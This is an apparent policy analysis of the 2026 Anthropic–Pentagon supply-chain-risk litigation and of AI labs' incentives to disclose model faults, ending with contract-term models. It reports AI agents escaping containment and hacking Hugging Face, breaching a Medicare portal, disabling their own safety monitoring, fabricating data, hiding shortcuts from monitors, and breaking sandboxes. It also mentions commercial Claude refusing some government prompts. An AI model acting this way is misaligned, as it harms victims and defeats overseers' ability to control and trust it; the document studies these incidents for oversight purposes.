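The fullest account of the dispute is the August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

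In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email from December 4 until March 4. In January, Hegseth's memo made the demand a rule for all AI contracts, and Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

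Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors "that have never raised" them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

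Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

The paperwork came afterward, starting with a four-page risk memo that Michael wrote on March 2, the next business day. On March 3 Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes. One covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Any agency can use the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with new contract wording attached, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information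 officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to file two cases because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington.

### Anthropic's case for its two limits

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't good enough for lethal autonomous warfare or surveillance. Amodei told Michael that Claude couldn't do the former reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." In a January 15 email, he wrote that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise.

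Anthropic acted much as the drone lab would if it told the Pentagon not to use its model for targeting until the lab had fixed the invented positions. Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how its model failed, and it shared what it knew before anyone was hurt. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if the terms were unacceptable.

Anthropic also raised two objections that a more reliable Claude wouldn't have resolved. It said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values," and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The emails quoted in the court order contain no error rates, so an official reading them couldn't easily have separated a technical warning from a moral objection.

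Anthropic could also say that its limits didn't keep the military from doing anything it wanted to do. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides were mainly arguing about who would decide on the limits.

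### The Pentagon's case against a supplier with a veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military can't base its plans on a supplier that may refuse lawful work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the government in court. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty." In April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche similarly said that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, MeriTalk reported.

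Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. An officer defending a base against a missile attack might not have time to call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an offer to grant exceptions leaves the decision with the vendor.

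In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit appeals panel relied on how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon would also need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape each one. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," the judges wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes.

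The Pentagon weakened this argument by starting with a different one that it later dropped. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model once it was running on military systems, government lawyers told Lin that such access wasn't the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its rivals.

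A military has good reason to care whether it can trust a supplier. A supplier that opposes certain uses has more motive to bias its next model against them than one that doesn't care. But Anthropic had stated its objections openly and offered to leave, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides when to install it.

### A question about an operation

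One of Michael's reasons for distrusting Anthropic is highly relevant to concealment. During what he called a time of active military operations, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports that Anthropic filed with the court named the contractor as Palantir, and Bot Mutiny reported that the mission was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

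The government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or morality. Michael also didn't identify anything Anthropic did to stop the mission. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, so asking a contractor is one of the few ways it could learn that the model had failed in use. If the drone lab's engineers heard that a patrol had gone to an empty field, they would want to ask Palantir what the model had reported. After Michael's memo, the lab's lawyers might tell them not to. Fear would then have stopped the lab from looking for a fault, even though it wasn't hiding one it knew about.

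### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Much of the evidence for Anthropic's case came from the government's own documents. Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth, in his announcement, attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

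Lin didn't believe the government's lawyers. The two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She also noted that the lawyers now feared secret tampering whatever the contract said, which would mean Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment by accepting the term. This last point seems weaker, because Hegseth's ultimatum plainly implied that Anthropic could escape punishment that way.

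She found other problems with the designation:

- The defense statute is about an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had taken an open position in a negotiation.
- Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one while he was also negotiating with Anthropic.
- Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
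- Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work.

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another vendor through ordinary purchasing decisions. It therefore protects a lab from being blacklisted for what it says in public, but not from losing its contract.

### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 act defines supply chain risk more broadly than the defense statute does. Its definition includes the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use.

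Katsas concluded that the government didn't need to show a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions," but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over the delay and expense of checking every contractor's possible uses of Claude. He held that the lack of advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had since argued its case to Hegseth and lost.

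The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it hadn't caused the exclusion. In the opinion, excerpted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for safety limits since its founding, and that the Pentagon had still given it a contract in July 2025. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when Anthropic gave its final refusal. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, noting that in the same post Hegseth had also demanded access for every lawful purpose.

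The timeline can't settle which court is right about what caused the ban. Anthropic had refused the term in private for weeks without punishment, which supports Lin, but it had also criticized the Pentagon's position in public for weeks without punishment, which supports Katsas. Amodei then did both at once by publishing the final refusal, and the ban came the next day.

The disagreement doesn't much affect the fourth premise. Neither court found that Claude had given the military wrong answers or exceeded its instructions. The closest thing to a performance problem was that the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Another lab wouldn't conclude from the case that it should test its model more thoroughly, whether Anthropic lost its place for speaking out or for refusing a contract term.

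### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the 2018 act didn't authorize the exclusion. The act lists "manipulate" after phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She read it in that company to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, according to the passages quoted by Bot Mutiny. In her view, Congress hadn't meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Having decided the case on that ground, she didn't rule on free speech. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gets her position backwards, stating that she thought Anthropic did fit the definition.)

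The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "adversary" from the older statute. But its reading is very broad, because any lab that trains a model to refuse some requests is shaping the product so that it denies a function. If the drone lab fixed its model by training it to give no position when the video feed drops out, the same words could describe that fix. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the lab was necessary for national security, and it probably never would over such a sensible fix, but the lab would be depending on the Pentagon's good sense for protection.

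Henderson's reading makes deception part of the offense, so it would treat an open vendor better than a secretive one. Under the majority's reading, openness doesn't help and may hurt, because a lab that publishes more about its safety training gives the government more to quote. Katsas supported his account of Claude's restrictions with Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains the model, including statements by Amodei and by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

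Henderson also wrote that any company replacing Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ..."

### Why both rulings stand

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defense statute for national security systems | 2018 act, open to any agency |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
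| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside, February 27 directives blocked | Exclusion upheld |

The two courts ruled on different designations. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under the 2018 act, so Lin couldn't overturn the designation made under it. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower defense statute. The courts contradict each other about why the Pentagon acted, but the government can obey both rulings.

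In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and defense contractors can use it in work for other customers. MeriTalk described the same division in April, under temporary rulings from the two courts.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Its petition argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat. The petition was still undecided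 on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the most it could earn in a year from its Pentagon agreement.

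The government offered no competing estimate but pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because she had blocked the measures on March 26, after less than a month in force. She was right that growth under her injunction doesn't show the ban was harmless. The injunction also meant that Anthropic's forecast was never tested. The company made that forecast while asking for the injunction, and the forecast assumed a ban on business with all agencies and all defense contractors. The surviving exclusion is narrower and should cost Anthropic less.

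The evidence that customers were alarmed is stronger. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt." Several law firms told clients that defense contractors might be safest reconsidering their ties with the company. One business partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no role in the dispute. Anthropic lost business in that case, but most of the customer inquiries may not have led to lost business.

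Even a small risk of such a ban could discourage the drone lab from testing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ban would cost the lab $2 billion, and that reporting a fault could start a quarrel that ends in one, while hiding the fault carries no such risk. Suppose also that the only other cost of reporting is the repair. In the model, if reporting a fault costs the lab $25 million or more on average, excluding the repair, the lab won't look for faults it would have to report. A 1.25% chance that reporting leads to a ban is enough to reach that limit. At 2.75%, the lab would also hide a fault it had found by accident.

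### Evidence of chilled debate

Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that the measures had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray." Their members feared that the government might do the same to them without findings or process. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could be misused.

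In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. After the September ruling, the trade association CCIA complained that the decision had widened the meaning of supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

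These statements of fear come from people with an interest in the outcome. The associations wrote to persuade judges, and they represent companies that want to keep both their contracts and their freedom to set terms. Nobody has counted how many fault reports labs sent the Pentagon before and after February 27, or checked whether labs now publish less about their models' weaknesses. The people who filed briefs hadn't been silenced, and government lawyers noted that Anthropic "continues to speak freely." This is weak evidence that nobody else was silenced, because an engineer frightened into silence wouldn't have signed a brief.

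The briefs were also mostly about public debate, but a lab can report a fault in private. For months Amodei privately warned Michael about Claude's failure modes, and the exchanges stayed respectful. Anthropic got into trouble when it took the argument to the public, on Lin's account, or when it refused to sign, on the D.C. Circuit's. A lab that privately told the Pentagon about a fault and left the decision to officers might have been safe on either account.

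A lab preparing to report that its model can't be trusted with targeting still couldn't be sure the report would be welcome. Hegseth held it against Anthropic that other vendors had "never raised" its concerns. He was talking about limits on use, not reliability, but the lab might reasonably wonder whether he would see the difference.

### What another vendor would learn

A safer model would have helped Anthropic only a little. If Claude had been reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the company might have dropped one of its two limits. But the Pentagon was demanding access for uses that Anthropic considered unsafe, not complaining about reliability. A rival with a less reliable model would have kept its contract if it had no objections to those uses.

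Keeping quiet about limits would help a vendor only if Lin is right about why Anthropic was excluded. If the D.C. Circuit is right, a private refusal is as dangerous as a public one. It would be far worse for a lab to accept the term and secretly train its model to avoid the uses it dislikes. Anthropic won over Lin and Henderson largely because it had been open about its restrictions, and a hidden restriction is close to the sabotage that both statutes were written to stop. Nothing in this dispute, however, made it riskier for a vendor to keep quiet about faults.

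The most practical lesson is to settle terms before signing, though Anthropic had in a sense already done so. The Pentagon's suppliers had accepted a policy that included Anthropic's limits, and the Pentagon later reopened the question. A lab negotiating today at least knows what the Pentagon will demand and can either agree or stay out.

If labs follow that advice, the Pentagon will have fewer disputes with its vendors during a war. It will also tend to end up with the vendors that have the fewest reservations about how it uses their models.

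## Safety failures at the labs and what happened to their contracts

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business without any finding that Claude had performed unsafely. The fourth premise, that the buyer punishes unsafe performance, could still be partly true if the Pentagon also drops labs whose models perform unsafely. xAI and OpenAI, two other Pentagon suppliers, have had serious public failures since July 2025, and there is no sign that either lost military business because of them.

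| Incident | When it became known | Who disclosed it | Known effect on Pentagon business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok produces antisemitic output, July 2025 | Immediately | Nobody had to, because the posts were public | Award of up to $200 million announced days later; Grok joined GenAI.mil in August 2026 |
| OpenAI models hack the start-up Hugging Face during testing | July 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil in August 2026, about eight weeks late, for unknown reasons |
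| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI told the government, and the prime minister told the public | None known |
| 19 cases of misbehavior by OpenAI's models, January to October 2026 | Mostly September and October 2026 | OpenAI, though outsiders had exposed some earlier incidents first | None known |
| OpenAI agents weaken the company's safety monitoring | October 20, 2026 | OpenAI | None known |

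The Pentagon is not known to have opened an inquiry, issued a public rebuke or changed a contract term in response to any of OpenAI's incidents. Officials may have complained in private or taken action that drew little coverage.

Five incidents are too few to prove that the Pentagon never punishes this kind of failure. Unless the chance of cancellation after discovery is above 37.5%, the drone lab doesn't look for a fault it could repair quietly. Even at that rate, five independent incidents would lead to no cancellations about 10% of the time. These five aren't independent, since four involve the same company.

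### Grok's award

In July 2025 an update caused xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce many racist and antisemitic comments, including one in which it called itself "MechaHitler." Days later the Pentagon announced xAI's award, and the company launched a product line called Grok for Government, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

The Pentagon had probably chosen xAI before the update, so the award is weak evidence of how officials weighed the fault. Their later decisions are better evidence. In May 2026 they signed an agreement with SpaceX, xAI's new owner, for classified networks, and in August they put Grok on GenAI.mil.

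By then xAI had had more than a year to fix the model, and vendors have less reason to hide faults from a buyer that forgives the ones they fix. But the episode showed that a single update could change Grok's behavior in ways that would embarrass any customer. According to Vincent, Grok and ChatGPT both had to pass a security review called Impact Level 5 before joining the platform. That review covers how safely a system stores and processes sensitive data, so a model could pass it and still insult its users or invent vehicle positions.

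xAI did face a threat of contract loss that summer, for a different reason. President Trump had fallen out publicly with Elon Musk, the company's owner, and threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

### OpenAI's agents and the Pentagon launch

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped containment during a test and hacked Hugging Face. The White House was soon monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after the first signs of trouble (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to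 give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge its models' risks (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*).

On the same day, Under Secretary Emil Michael was praising ChatGPT to reporters. OpenAI was gaining military work while Congress was investigating it.

The delay to ChatGPT's launch on GenAI.mil is the only possible sign of a penalty. In June OpenAI expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT launched there on August 31, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The hack may have prolonged the testing. But OpenAI had already missed its early July date when the hack became public in the second half of July, so something else probably caused at least part of the delay.

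The hack may still have made vendors nervous about their contracts. In early August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the government "to keep federal contracts flowing." This is the best evidence that a safety failure made vendors fear for government business, but it doesn't show whether the fear led to better testing or only to better proposals. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the resulting safety process are confidential.

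### Why the Pentagon may have let the failures pass

Officials could reasonably answer that they hadn't bought the models that misbehaved. The agent that breached the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The Pentagon uses a separate version, ChatGPT Mil, mostly for paperwork such as planning and logistics documents.

However, a fault in how a lab trains its internal models may also affect the models it sells. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, may have rewarded cheating they failed to detect. If so, the models OpenAI sells may also have learned to cheat, and the Pentagon had good reason to ask about them.

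Punishing OpenAI alone might also have achieved little, because its rivals had similar problems. According to *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites* (Greenbaum, 2026), Anthropic, Meta and Google have also admitted to rogue agents. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that in November, federal investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and used all four to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks.

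The Pentagon also had few people assigned to respond to such failures, and its leaders wanted to move quickly. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In late September, the same week Australia revealed the Medicare breach, the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

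The government has acted quickly on a different kind of AI danger. In June 2026 the Commerce Department effectively banned two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over fears that hackers could misuse them. About two weeks later it let a small group of customers use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited its own new model to customers the administration approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Michael said in June that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). These measures restricted whom the labs could sell to but did not change their military contracts. They also addressed misuse, whereas the drone lab's problem is a model that fails when its intended users operate it.

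Anthropic itself warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and some of Trump's allies then blamed the company for the extra scrutiny. A lab could conclude that warnings bring trouble, though staying quiet might not have helped for long, since the government also restricted OpenAI's model.

### What OpenAI reported, and when

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehavior by its models under a new framework, and by October 16 it had listed 19 cases. Some resemble the drone lab's fault. In one, a model couldn't find earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up. In another, a model repeatedly left notes for its future self that included "Be transparent only if asked." OpenAI volunteered these reports, which a company trying to protect its image probably wouldn't have done.

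But OpenAI promised the framework only after outsiders revealed that its agents had taken over a German wiki page and used it as a message board. The framework is also voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), so nobody outside the company knows how many cases it has left out.

Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four it added in October all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one of the four, which OpenAI rated "critical," a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from its evaluations and from reinforcement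 learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It published its most recent case, from October 6, within 10 days.

OpenAI couldn't have reported what it hadn't noticed. Whether it should have noticed sooner depends on how diligent it was, and the public record doesn't show whether it had limited monitoring because of cost, inattention or a preference not to know. On September 25 it also disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, though it found no access to nonpublic SEC information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). On October 20 it reported that agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

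### The Medicare breach

OpenAI has less excuse for its delay in notifying Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents the government released to parliament, which make it possible to divide the delay into stages.

In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get nonpublic data from a health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and nonpublic data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for the portal on September 10.

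The first 54 days of the delay can be explained by OpenAI not having looked for the breach yet. But for at least 29 more days, it knew about the breach and didn't tell the victim. The Pentagon's rule for cyber incidents, which didn't apply here, allows 72 hours to report them.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for public tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The company explained fairly frankly that a model had made the server carry out instructions and had read internal files, and it offered evidence and a briefing. The Australian government was slow too, taking nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government said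 the agent hadn't accessed any personal information.

Australia was a victim of this agent but hadn't bought it, so it had no contract for the agent to cancel. OpenAI might still have worried about its other government business. It knew about the breach by August 12, ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's platform on August 31, and Australia got the email 10 days later. That timing would fit a decision to delay the notice to protect the launch. But OpenAI had disclosed the more alarming Hugging Face hack in July, before the launch, and there's no evidence that anyone at the company connected the Medicare notice with the Pentagon. A backlog of incidents or cautious lawyers could explain the delay just as well.

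### Bad news in system cards

Labs also publish unfavorable results in system cards and similar reports on how new models did in safety testing. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

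Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that it had accidentally penalized a model during one training run for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A program office that penalizes labs for the faults they admit could likewise see fewer admissions and a larger share of faults go unreported.

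All three labs had or wanted Pentagon business when they published these reports, which is good evidence that labs will publish some bad news while selling to the military. But each lab chooses most of its own tests and decides how to present the results. Anthropic's 39% is embarrassing, but next to 3.1% it also makes the new model look good. The reports also mostly describe the general models, so they can't show how a version adapted for the military behaves on a classified network.

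Caution has also slowed OpenAI's work. In July the company took a misaligned internal model offline to build new safeguards and published a report on it. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi called this "one hell of a candid report." He also quoted an interview in which Sam Altman said the company was slowing some training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment." OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks. Because it is competing with other labs, that time could be worth more to it than a Pentagon prototype agreement.

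### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

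Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information was involved and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing work they believed was necessary for safety.

The effect on other employees may not depend on who was right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees exposed the faults at Northrop and Bradken, so a fault is likely to stay hidden longer at a lab whose staff are afraid to talk to outsiders. No one has yet measured whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious.

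### Whether military contracts had anything to do with it

Nothing known about the dismissals connects them to military contracts. OpenAI had other reasons to guard information in October, such as protecting trade secrets, limiting its exposure in lawsuits and avoiding bad publicity. Its Pentagon agreement was also tiny compared with its revenue.

The same is true of OpenAI's disclosures. The company had reason to publish its incidents because researchers and journalists were finding some of them first, senators were asking questions, and commercial customers wanted to know whether its agents were safe to use. Some of its staff also said they wanted the company to be more open.

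Under the incentive model, a lab sure of keeping its contract won't look for faults. OpenAI searched billions of runs for them, so it must have had reasons largely unrelated to the Pentagon. Those reasons may not extend to military work. Customers may leave after reading that an agent made an unauthorized payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, but they will never hear about a wrong answer on a classified network.

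### What a useful record would contain

Almost all publicly known incidents come from civilian products and the labs' own tests. If a model gave soldiers false positions in Iran, the evidence is probably classified, and the lab may not have it either. A lab may also have privately reported faults to the Pentagon, with or without losing work as a result. The public parts of the contracts don't show which incidents the labs must report.

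Someone with access to both sides' records, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, could settle much of this. For each serious fault, the inspector would need to know when the lab learned of it, when it told the Pentagon, who else had noticed by then, and what happened to the lab's military business over the following year. If labs that reported faults lost more work than labs whose faults the Pentagon discovered, the next vendor would have a financial reason not to report.

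Comparing when a lab told different customers about the same fault would help to separate the motives for delay. If it told commercial customers after five days and the Pentagon after 40, fear of the Pentagon's reaction would be a likely reason, although security rules can also slow a report. If both waited 40 days, the lab was probably just slow or secretive with everyone.

A list of known faults would not show whether a lab had deliberately avoided looking for others, so the inspector would also have to ask for the tests that engineers proposed and managers rejected, and the reasons the managers gave at the time.

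## Contract terms that would make disclosure pay

The Pentagon could write its contracts so that a lab never loses much by reporting a fault, but no known agreement does this. Such terms would have to meet fairly precise conditions. In the drone lab example, the contract is worth $200 million, the chance of a serious fault is 30%, and the buyer discovers one fault in five. If the lab must report any fault it finds, it will look for faults only if reporting one costs it less than $25 million, or 12.5% of the contract.

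### Smaller losses for reported faults

A contract could allow cancellation only for serious faults that the lab didn't report. If the lab reported one, the Pentagon could stop using the affected function and deduct up to 5% of the contract price. Looking for faults would then cost the lab $7.5 million on average, compared with $12 million if it didn't look, so the lab would have a financial reason to look.

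Officials also need authority to take measures stronger than a complaint but short of canceling a contract. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a provision in the House version of the 2027 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The provision would let the executives who manage groups of programs rate contractors, restructure contracts, recommend termination and mark good performers for preference.

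These terms are weakest at renewal. Suppose the lab hopes for a second $200 million contract and would lose both if the Pentagon discovered an unreported fault. If reporting a fault cut its chance of winning the second contract by more than 27.5 percentage points, the lab would stop looking for faults despite the 5% cap. The Pentagon could require officials to explain in writing why they didn't renew, but an official who wanted another vendor could usually find an acceptable reason.

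### A heavier penalty for hiding

With the 5% cap, reporting a known fault costs the lab $15 million including the repair, while hiding it costs $60 million on average. The existing penalty is therefore more than enough, unless the Pentagon is unlikely to notice the fault. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the extra penalty for hiding the fault has to exceed $100 million, or half the value of the contract, before reporting is cheaper.

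The Pentagon would also have to prove that the lab knew about the fault. A contract could require a senior executive to certify every 90 days that the lab has reported every serious fault it knows about, since a false certification is easier to prove than deliberate silence. But an executive who has avoided learning about faults can sign honestly, and in the model a bigger penalty for hiding faults never gives a lab a reason to search for them.

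### Paying for the search, and requiring it

Paying the lab's $3 million search bill helps only a little. The lab would then be willing to search for faults as long as reporting one would lose it no more than 17.5% of the contract, up from 12.5%. The table shows what happens if the Pentagon discovers only 5% of faults, which may be realistic for rare misbehavior. Amounts are average costs in millions of dollars.

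| Terms | Looking | Not looking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for reporting capped at 5% | 7.5 | 3 | Lab doesn't look |
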